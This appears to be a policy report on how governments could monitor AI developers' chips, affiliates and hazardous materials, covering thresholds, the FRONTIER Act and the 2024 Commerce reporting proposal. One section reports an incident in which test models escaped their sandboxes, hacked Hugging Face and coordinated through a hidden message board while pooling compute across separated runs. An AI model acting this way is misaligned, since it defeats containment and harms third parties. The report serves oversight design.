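# Monitoring compute and dangerous inputs held by AI developers and their affiliates

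## What would be monitored, and why

Monitoring would cover the computing power that AI developers and their affiliates hold for training and running AI models, and any pathogens, toxic chemicals, radioactive sources or hazardous data in their possession. Governments that monitor these inputs hope to learn of a danger while they can still act. Regulation of computing power is recent, but dangerous materials have been subject to licences, inspections and inventories for much longer, mostly under rules written for hospitals, factories and research laboratories.

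Compute is the computing power that trains or runs AI models, together with the chips that supply it. An operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation), is one arithmetic step. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of operations it uses. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations and its older GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹. The capacity of a cluster, a group of chips networked closely enough to work on one task, is measured in operations per second.

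The length of a training run is the total number of operations it requires divided by the number the cluster performs per second. Suppose each chip in a cluster of 100,000 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The cluster then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ per second, enough to complete a run of GPT-4's size in about six days and a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. An overseer who knows a cluster's specifications can therefore work out what its owner is able to train on it.

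A frontier developer is a company that trains models above a legal compute threshold. In September 2024, Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard, though each law sets its own figure. A dangerous input is a material, device or dataset that could contribute directly to mass harm. In its 2024 review of AI regulation, the research group Convergence Analysis sorts the hazards into the usual four groups: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

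### Monitoring and control

Monitoring means knowing who holds an input and how much of it, while control means deciding who may hold it. Belfield's proposals for training runs show the difference. Under a duty to notify, a company can go ahead with a planned run once it has told the government. Pre-approval would make the company wait until a regulator is satisfied about the risks, as already happens with rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

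Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a government needs largely the same infrastructure to steer or slow AI development as to halt it. He recommends building it early, at what he considers a small cost, so that governments keep the option of restraint. A company that fears a halt could see the same argument as a reason to oppose a chip register from the start.

Monitoring also involves more than collecting reports. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions and treats developers' own reports as no substitute for outside oversight.

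### Three routes to harm

Belfield wrote in 2024 that, until recently, governments learned of a new leading model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. A company could therefore train a dangerous system before any official knew of it. This matters because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and a trained model is hard to contain. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors that serve as AI chips) to train, but only a few to run afterwards. The weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) total around one terabyte for the top openly available models, and anyone with access can copy them. Barnett doubts that a developer could ever prove to a rival state that it had deleted every copy. Monitoring proposals focus on training because that is the stage that needs a large, conspicuous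 facility.

Misuse of materials by staff or intruders is a separate concern, because a person who intends harm needs a physical substance as well as a design. Convergence Analysis recounts an experiment in which researchers reversed the aim of a drug-discovery model so that it searched for toxic molecules. They obtained 40,000 candidates in under six hours, but someone would still have had to make them. Similarly, a genetic sequence is harmless until a laboratory or commercial supplier turns it into DNA, which is the point at which synthesis screening applies. Records of stocks and withdrawals are meant to expose an employee who diverts material or an outsider who takes it. This concern arises only where a developer or an affiliate has a laboratory or a store of materials.

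Any developer's data and model weights could be stolen. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal groups and insiders. Companies may have improved their security since then.

An AI system could also obtain or use resources without authorization, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated environments, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI had never meant to release was mainly responsible. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026)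 counted about 1,200 agents, or separately running copies of the models, involved. They communicated through an improvised message board and pooled computing power across runs that OpenAI had intended to keep separate.

OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own systems only on 20 July, about a week after the main break-in, though it had earlier chances to do so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that outside researchers later traced probing of Hugging Face back to May. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public.

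A register of OpenAI's chips would have shown nothing wrong during those weeks, because the company's own hardware had not moved or changed hands. The evidence was in records of use, such as network traffic, credentials and the activity of each run. Rules that apply only once a model goes on the market would also have missed the danger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames.

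Observers disagree about how far the AI acted on its own. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects that people chose to switch off the safeguards and that the system followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the events show the highest level of autonomy yet in a language model's cyber operations. The disagreement matters more for assigning blame than for monitoring, because on either account an overseer would have needed to know which safeguards were off and what the test machines could access.

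### What makes an input monitorable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for monitoring compute ahead of other inputs because outsiders can detect it, officials can count it, its holders can keep others from using it, and few suppliers make it.

Large clusters are detectable because they need so much electricity. A system of eight Nvidia H100 chips, a common type when Sastry and colleagues wrote, draws 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, 100,000 chips draw about 128 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. The buildings can cover several football fields, and they need permits and a power supply that the local grid operator has to plan for. An owner might still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data center also does not show what its chips are doing, since most data centers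 run ordinary software alongside AI.

Counting chips is simple, and each type has a known speed and memory. Measuring how many operations went into training a finished model is harder, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are not yet fully standardized. A chip count is therefore a more reliable guide to what a company could have trained than to what it did train.

Excludability matters for monitoring as well as control. Whoever possesses a chip can disconnect other users, and computing time that one customer takes is unavailable to another. This also puts someone, usually a cloud company that rents out the chips, in a position to know who the users are. It gives governments leverage too. Belfield suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in a reporting scheme.

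A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Belfield notes that many steps in chip production have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export-control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. With so few factories, officials could record new chips as they leave the production line. Barnett considers this much easier than finding chips that have already been sold, some to smugglers who keep no formal records.

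Compute monitoring depends on dangerous models continuing to need large clusters. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take 100 chips in a little over six years at the slowest rate, or in about 20 months at the fastest. This range is too wide to predict when compute monitoring will stop working, but it suggests that a fixed threshold will catch less each year. Spreading training across many small sites would also make detection harder, because no single site would stand out.

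Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate data low on detectability and supplier concentration, and medium on the other two. They do not rate pathogens or radioactive sources, but these can be assessed on the same properties, and most of the answers follow from physical differences.

| Property | 100,000-chip cluster | Vial of virus | Radioactive source | Data file |
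|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable from outside | Yes, by its buildings and power use | No; it fits in a freezer and emits nothing | At short range, unless shielding blocks the radiation | No |
| Countable | Yes, by number and type of chip | Vials can be counted, but the virus multiplies | Yes; its activity is measurable and decays at a known rate | Its size is known, the number of copies is not |
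| Excludable | Yes | Until someone takes a sample | Yes | Until someone makes a copy |
| Few suppliers | Yes | No; sources include nature, existing collections and DNA synthesis | Partly; most come from reactors or accelerators | No; anyone with a copy can supply it |

No single monitoring method works for every input. Material accounting, in which inspectors compare recorded stock, receipts and removals with a physical count, works well for radioactive sources because a stolen source would be missing from the count. It works badly for viruses because a technician can take a few drops from a vial and grow the virus elsewhere without changing the number of vials. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so even a perfect inventory would show no loss. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm as a sign that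 information is hard to control.

The overseer of a virus collection has to rely on records of who opened the freezer and what work they did, along with checks on orders for new DNA. For a hazardous file, the useful evidence is a log of who opened or moved it, and the file has to be protected before anyone makes an unauthorized copy. An overseer can start monitoring a computing cluster from outside, using sales records, electricity supply and satellite images, which would show a data center but not a freezer inside it. The incident at OpenAI shows why the overseer would also need records of what the chips were running.

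### Separate rules for chips and materials

Compute and dangerous materials fall under separate rules. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 once addressed both. As Convergence Analysis describes it, the order told the Department of Commerce to collect reports from developers of powerful models, including the results of tests on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. A different part of the order told the White House science office to design a framework for screening DNA orders, which federal research funders would then require their grantees' suppliers to follow. Different officials ran the two programmes, which collected information from different companies.

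One provision of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI linked compute reporting to biological danger. It required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold that Belfield describes. But it did not require them to report what pathogens or equipment they held. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

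A 2024 review by Convergence Analysis found that neither the European Union nor China had binding requirements specific to AI models that could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The EU's AI Act lists those hazards among the risks of general-purpose models but sets no specific rules for them. The review covered only three jurisdictions at one point in time, so combined rules for compute and dangerous inputs may exist elsewhere or have been adopted since. Where the rules are separate, a developer that trains a biology model on its own cluster and tests the results in its own laboratory deals with one authority about the chips and another about the samples, and neither authority is required to find out what the other knows.

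## Who counts as holding an input: owners, tenants and affiliates

A single AI chip can have several holders. One company owns it, another owns the building, a third rents the computing time, and investors may own parts of all three. Biological materials can also have several holders, as when a developer pays an outside laboratory to run experiments. A register that listed only what developers own would leave out much of what they can use.

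Developers have announced arrangements of each kind. In January 2025 OpenAI announced the Stargate Project, a new company that would build data centers for its use. The initial equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would expand its use of Google's cloud, as a tenant, to as many as one million of Google's AI chips. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 model had designed protein-making experiments for an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. That work was harmless, but it shows that a developer can direct experiments without having a laboratory.

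Renting can also defeat rules that depend on ownership. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese AI developers could use chips that the United States restricts by renting computing power in overseas data centers. The Department of Commerce issued an interim rule to address this on 16 November 2026.

### Control, ownership and use

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, counts a company as a developer's affiliate if either controls the other or the same person controls both, directly or through other companies. The law adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own to determine whether the developer is large.

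Control generally means the power to direct how a company is run, and a majority of the shares is only one way to get it. A developer with 40% of a company might control it if the other shares are scattered among many small investors, or if a contract lets the developer appoint most of the board. An overseer judging control therefore has to read shareholder agreements, and the company may dispute whether they give the developer control.

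A fixed ownership share is easier to check. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, adopted such a test in its Affiliates Rule in September 2025. Exporters already needed licences to supply companies on certain government lists, including the Entity List, which names foreign parties that the United States considers a security concern. The rule extended the same restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties hold at least a 50% stake. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the agency's reason was that restricted parties had been able to operate through "legally distinct" subsidiaries and affiliates.

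According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, an exporter adds together the stakes of all the listed owners, so holdings of 30% and 20% by two listed companies reach the threshold. A company that meets the test also counts as a covered owner, so the exporter applies the same test to the companies it owns. If a listed company owns half of a second company, and the second owns half of a third, the rule covers the third as well, even though the listed company's economic share in it is only 25%. A listed party that controls a foreign company through board seats but owns less than half of it does not trigger the rule. American companies are exempt regardless of who owns them.

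Exporters often do not know exactly how much of a customer a listed party owns. If they know it owns part of the customer but cannot determine the share, they must investigate further or apply for a licence, according to Mondaq. A compute register could adopt a similar rule, which would make the companies that want to trade responsible for tracing ownership.

The rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports. On 9 November 2026 the agency extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The law firm Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has not changed the rule's substance and that the requirements will return after that date unless the agency acts again.

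Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November the Department of Commerce added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company alleged to have helped supply restricted chips to China. While the suspension lasts, their unlisted foreign subsidiaries do not automatically face the same restrictions.

Rules for dangerous materials more often start from possession or use. For instance, the US rules on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins require anyone who possesses, uses or transfers them to register. An inspector can check who holds the material without knowing who owns the company. Chips complicate this because the data center operator or cloud provider usually possesses them, while the tenant uses them. A law on compute would have to specify which of the two must report, or require reports from both.

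### The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill for federal oversight of frontier developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Its definition of an affiliate covers an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", one that "is through such intermediary controlled by such other entity", and one that is "through such intermediary under common control with such other entity". All three cases require an intermediary, and the definitions do not explain what counts as control.

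Suppose a developer directly owns all the shares of a laboratory company. The developer controls the laboratory, but not through an intermediary, so on a literal reading the laboratory is not its affiliate. If the developer puts a holding company between the two, the laboratory becomes an affiliate, but the holding company does not. Two companies that the same parent owns directly are harder to classify, because a lawyer could argue that the parent is the intermediary.

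This is probably a drafting error. American securities rules have long defined affiliates by control exercised "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries", and the bill's wording looks like that formula with its first half missing. The bill shows other signs of haste. Its definitions are numbered from 1 to 22, but it refers elsewhere to "subsection (l)" and "subsection (o)" of the same section, apparently left over from an earlier draft that used letters.

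A court might read the missing word back in to avoid an absurd result. But developers would have good reason to argue for the literal reading, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office puts civil penalties at up to $1 million per violation per day. The new Under Secretary of Commerce who would run the scheme could not easily settle the matter, because the meaning of "affiliate" is not among the subjects on which the bill lets that official make rules. The safest correction is for Congress to add the words "directly or".

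### Size tiers

The definition matters because the bill counts affiliates when it measures a developer's size. Every frontier developer has some duties, but heavier ones apply to a developer that, "together with its affiliates", passes both a revenue test and a spending test over the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI-related development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
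| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A large developer must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. A very large one must also retain a licensed outside organisation to assess its risk controls continuously. The calculation is repeated on the first day of each month, and the three-year window makes it hard to avoid a tier by delaying a purchase for a few months.

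The spending test covers rented compute. It counts what a company pays for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however its accountants record the spending, so a cloud bill for a training run counts just as a purchase of chips does. The list omits running a finished model for customers, so a developer might argue that chips used for that purpose fall outside the test.

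Leaving out directly owned subsidiaries could move a developer down two tiers. Suppose a company spends $12 billion on AI over three years and sells its services through a directly owned subsidiary. Customers pay the subsidiary $6 billion. The developer counts as very large if the subsidiary is an affiliate. Otherwise, the developer may have no revenue of its own and would stay in the lowest tier, and the subsidiary would not be covered at all because it has never trained a model. The developer would have to explain why any fees the subsidiary pays it should not count as revenue, and a regulator could insist on using the group's combined accounts. The bill's definitions do not specify whether gross revenue means combined revenue.

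The U.S. House of Representatives bill allows the Under Secretary only to raise the thresholds, so the Under Secretary could not lower them in response to such splitting. The bill also requires a review at least every two years of whether an increase is warranted.

Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the text was still not public ten days later. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, list wider incident reporting and new disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and add that Obernolte had not signed on to the revision. The changes reported so far do not include the affiliate definition or the size tiers, but it is unconfirmed whether the revised bill alters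 either.

A reported change to the bill could affect whether the federal definition or California's applies. The July version would stop states from imposing new obligations in the areas the bill covers, and Rep. Trahan's office named California's SB 53 as one of the laws that version targeted. The narrower federal definition could therefore have displaced California's broader one. According to Broadband Breakfast, the November outline would preserve state laws that are more protective than the bill. H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

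### An invented corporate group

The differences are easiest to see in a single corporate group. Suppose a developer directly owns 60% of a biology company that keeps a collection of pathogens. The developer also owns 40% of a joint venture with 80,000 chips. Two investment firms each own 30% of the venture, and no shareholder controls it alone. A contract reserves half of the venture's chips for the developer. The developer also leases 70,000 chips from a cloud provider in which it has no stake.

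None of the laws described above would require the developer to list all of these inputs. The table uses their tests to determine what the developer holds.

| Test | Biology company | Joint venture | Leased chips | Chips attributed to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or indirect control | Counts | Misses | Misses | 0 |
| Ownership of 50% or more | Counts | Misses | Misses | 0 |
| FRONTIER Act definition, read literally | Misses | Misses | Misses | 0 |
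| Physical possession | Misses; the biology company answers for itself | Misses; the venture answers for itself | Misses; the cloud provider answers for them | 0 |
| Use | Counts only materials that the developer's own projects use | Counts the 40,000 reserved chips | Counts all 70,000 | 110,000 |

Four of the five tests attribute no chips to a company that can train a frontier model. The leased chips alone, if networked together, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 41 days at the chip speed assumed in the earlier 100,000-chip cluster example.

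The use test covers the chips but can miss the pathogens. If the biology company runs its own projects, the developer does not use the collection, even though its majority stake probably allows it to appoint the managers and change the projects whenever it likes. The biology company would have to register its pathogens under the ordinary rules, but its registration would not show officials the AI developer's stake.

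Small changes in ownership or control can alter the results without changing how much computing power is available to the developer. If the developer acquires the right to appoint most of the venture's board, the control test attributes all 80,000 of the venture's chips to the developer, including those that other customers use. If the biology company buys 10% of the venture, the 50% test does the same, because the biology company is already a covered affiliate and its 10% is added to the developer's 40%.

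The FRONTIER Act's spending test would work better here than its affiliate definition. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, the 70,000 leased chips cost about $1.2 billion a year, or $3.7 billion over 36 months. Even if half the chips serve customers and their cost does not count, the developer still exceeds the $1 billion threshold for the large tier. Spending is evidence of a developer's size, but not of where its chips are or what they are running.

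### Splitting assets and casting the net too wide

A narrow test gives companies a reason to divide their assets. Suppose a law required a report from anyone using 50,000 chips or more. The invented developer could have two new subsidiaries lease 35,000 chips each from the cloud provider and then buy computing time from them. A test of direct or indirect control would add the two leases together. The FRONTIER Act's wording, read literally, might not, and a regulator would then have to prove that the developer was the real user. The developer could also avoid an ownership test set at 50% by cutting its stake in a venture from 50% to 49% and keeping its influence by contract.

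Companies have used similar methods to avoid export controls. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) states that some companies got around the Entity List and a related list of military users by forming affiliates to trade under other names. The law firm does not estimate how many. A listed company may lose all access to American goods, whereas an AI developer under a reporting law faces paperwork and audits. Developers may therefore have less incentive to split their assets, at least until the reports lead to restrictions.

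Broader tests cover companies that have little to do with AI. If the ownership threshold fell from 50% to 25%, all three shareholders in the joint venture would count as holders, including two investment firms that may never have seen the data center. Each would report 80,000 chips, so an official adding up the reports would count 240,000 chips when only 80,000 exist. Tests based on common control can be just as broad. If one conglomerate controls both an AI developer and a chain of hospitals, the hospitals count as the developer's affiliates, and their radioactive sources count as affiliate holdings even though the developer's staff have no access to them.

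The FRONTIER Act limits this problem for its size tiers by requiring both high revenue and high AI spending. The hospitals would add billions to the group's revenue but little to its AI spending, so they could not move a small developer into a higher tier by themselves. A register of chips and pathogens has no such limit, because it would list every affiliate's holdings.

A legislature could reduce both problems by using different tests for different purposes. A test of direct or indirect control could determine which companies in a group must report, so that a developer could not avoid reporting by forming a subsidiary. Each company would then report every cluster or collection it possesses or uses, naming the owner and the user separately. Passive investors would appear in the ownership records but would not have to file reports. In the invented group, the venture would report 80,000 chips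 and name the developer as the user of 40,000, while the developer would report the same 40,000 and its lease. An official could match the two entries and count each chip once, as long as both companies identified the cluster the same way.

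## Reporting computing power to the government

Besides defining which companies count as holders, a law has to specify what they report and when. The United States came closest to a general duty to report computing power in September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency, proposed a rule for developers of large models and holders of large clusters. The rule never took effect, but it is the fullest design available, and a later law could fill its gaps.

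### The Commerce proposal of 2024

President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on hardware as well as models. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to selected companies in January 2024, then proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to require regular reports.

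The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the reports as a study of the defence industry and relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries that support national defence. Its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) compares the plan to the agency's long-running surveys of other industries. Officials wanted to know how many companies had the hardware to build powerful models, whether the military could rely on those models, and whether an adversary could steal or misuse them.

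The duty would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. Universities and research centers would also have been covered. The definition probably left out subsidiaries incorporated abroad, because they are separate companies rather than branches. An American developer could have put a cluster in a Singaporean subsidiary and argued that no covered person had acquired it. BIS might have replied that the parent possessed the cluster through its subsidiary, but the proposal did not settle the question because it did not define an affiliate.

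BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time, which is a small burden for a company that can afford 100,000 AI chips.

A company would have had to notify BIS if it did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

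- conduct a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

BIS planned a separate survey for the biological models that the order covered at a lower threshold.

Machines joined by fast links counted as one cluster, even if some were connected only through other machines. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) quotes the executive order's definition, which covered only machines in a single data center but set a lower minimum network speed of 100 gigabits per second. BIS dropped the single-site condition, which made it harder to escape the rule by dividing a cluster between neighbouring buildings. However, it also tripled the minimum speed to 300 gigabits per second, which excluded some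 clusters the order would have covered, such as those with links of 200 gigabits per second.

The training trigger applied to "any AI model training run", without specifying whether to add up several runs on the same model. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's initial training and the same again for reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by receiving scores for its attempts. The developer could argue that neither run passes the 10²⁶ threshold. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act add later training to the original run, so the model would exceed the threshold with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶.

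### Filing dates and contents

Notifications were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and each covered the next six months of plans. BIS would then send questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. The company had 14 days to complete an unfinished filing and seven to clarify an answer. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to declare had to say so every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

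Reports covering six months of plans would usually let officials learn of a run before it began, provided the company had planned it by the filing date. If a company decided on 16 April to start a 29-day run at once, it would finish in mid-May. Its next notification would be due on 15 July, and its detailed answers might not arrive until mid-August, three months after training ended. Chaudhry, writing for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked BIS to require companies to report unforeseen capabilities within a week of discovering them. That would give BIS earlier warning about a model's capabilities. To learn of the run itself in time, BIS would have needed to require companies to notify it before starting any run above the threshold.

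The first notification was only an email identifying the activity. The substance would have come in the answers to BIS's questions, which had to cover four topics:

- current and planned training, and how the company protects it;
- who owns and possesses the model weights, and how they protect them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws;
- other information about safety, reliability or national security.

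This list omits the location and size of a cluster, although the order required both. BIS could have added them, because the list was only a minimum. The listed questions were mostly about models, so most would not have applied to a company that owned a large cluster but developed no models.

The rule might also have missed existing clusters. Acquiring a cluster and coming into possession of one both happen at a particular time, so if the rule was read literally, a company that had bought its chips before it took effect might have had nothing to declare. BIS's explanation of the rule does refer to companies that possess clusters, and the agency would presumably have relied on it. Chaudhry recommended that each company's first filing also describe its earlier activities.

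President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the proposal but left the Defense Production Act in place. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the department's spring 2025 agenda still listed the reporting rule at the final stage. The listing is weak evidence that BIS meant to go ahead, since the outlet marks new entries and this one was carried over from an earlier agenda. No final rule appears to have followed.

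### The cluster threshold in chips

The number of chips needed to reach 10²⁰ operations per second depends on the type of chip and how it stores numbers. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. This rating excludes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the advertised speed by skipping some calculations. BIS also excluded sparsity. The threshold therefore equals about 101,000 H100s, usually rounded to 100,000.

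Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a cluster never sustains its theoretical maximum. At 40% utilization, a cluster at the threshold completes 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, the same as the earlier 100,000-chip example. A cluster half that size takes about 58 days, so it could complete six such runs in a year, yet its owner would not have to report it as a cluster. A cluster one-tenth the size of the threshold cluster, about 10,000 H100s, could finish one run in less than ten months.

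Whoever conducted those runs would still have had to report them. But if the developer rented the smaller cluster, only the developer would have reported the training to BIS, not the cluster's owner. BIS would also have had no advance record of clusters that were large enough for such a run but had not yet been used for one.

A cluster needs fewer chips to reach the threshold if the chips are newer, but training at the threshold takes just as long, because the threshold is set in operations per second. Nvidia rates each chip in its GB200 systems, which many data centers use in 2026, at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 16-bit numbers. A cluster of 40,000 of these chips reaches the threshold and completes 10²⁶ operations in the same 29 days. A cluster of 20,000 takes 58 days and does not require a cluster report.

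Developers can also train with shorter numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. The proposal did not specify a number format, and the choice changes the count by as much as a factor of four.

| Number format | H100s needed to reach 10²⁰ per second | GB200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 4-bit | The chip has no 4-bit mode | 10,000 |

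A company with 15,000 GB200 chips would fall well below the threshold by the 16-bit figure and exceed it by the 4-bit one. BIS could have argued for the fastest format that developers use for training, since the rule referred to a theoretical maximum, while the company would have argued for 16-bit. The disagreement is wider for Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin. At Nvidia's figure of 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for 4-bit training, fewer than 3,000 chips reach the threshold. The government could avoid the dispute by requiring companies to report the model and number of their chips, from which officials can calculate the capacity in any format.

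### Laws in force and pending

The laws that have since taken effect, or soon will, apply to models and the companies that develop them, but none appears to require a list of chips.

The European Union has the lowest general compute threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model poses no such risk. A cluster at the American threshold would pass 10²⁵ operations in about three days, so the Commission would probably hear of a training run beforehand only if the provider reports it while it is still planned. The provider's technical documentation must include the computing power used to train the model, but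 this doesn't show what else the company could train.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers do not have to register, but according to The Paypers they must publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

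New York does require registration. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register before the law takes effect. Once it does, they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and, every three months, summarize the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries matter because the models behind the July 2026 intrusion were undergoing internal tests.

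WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that large developers must file a disclosure statement at least every other year and pay assessments to the state. The law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memorandum recording how they calculated their training compute. A company that follows this advice will have the figures on file, but none of the filings described in these accounts includes a chip inventory.

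A company that does not register may face enforcement action. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement would work. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. Its requirements are similar to California's, but it adds independent audits.

At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill discussed in the previous section, would require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. It would include:

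- the company's names and addresses;
- contact details for three people;
- for a privately held company, everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did during the past five years;
- for a publicly traded company, any owner of 50% or more.

Developers would renew the statement every year, or sooner if the information changed materially or a frontier model changed owner. Operating without one would cost $10,000 a day. The ownership details would help an official trace a developer's investors, but they would not reveal the subsidiaries and joint ventures that hold its chips.

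The bill's compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including later training. The July text prints this as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations, a threshold almost any model ever trained would meet. This is clearly a typographical error, and Congress would presumably correct it.

| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Models | Developers | Hardware stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal | Not in force | Training, security and test results | Who owns and possesses the weights | Only that a large cluster exists or is planned |
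| EU AI Act | In force | Notification above 10²⁵ operations | Identity of the provider | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | Public reports and incidents | Safety practices | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration open; in force from 1 January 2027 | Public reports, incidents and internal risks | Registration and disclosure statement | None reported |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Similar to California | Safety practices and audits | None reported |
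| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Public reports, incidents and internal risks | Registration and owners | No |

The state laws do not cover chips, which is consistent with their purpose. Barnett acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring of training may not suit a system based on legal liability or on reports about companies' safety frameworks. Enforcing such a system requires knowing whether a developer has tested its model and followed its own procedures. A government that later wanted to slow training would need to know where the chips are, and it would not have that information from these laws.

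### How thresholds lose their value

Critics object that algorithmic progress will soon make these thresholds outdated. At the slowest rate in Barnett's range, threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 25 months. At the fastest rate, sixtyfold a year, that drop will take less than seven months. The American laws would then not cover a developer that trained only models of that size. The EU's lower threshold would cover such a developer for about as long again before it also became outdated.

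Legislators could correct for the slower of the two rates every couple of years, but the faster one would make most statutes outdated before they took effect. Even at the slower rate, a threshold meant to keep covering a capability that initially took 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three.

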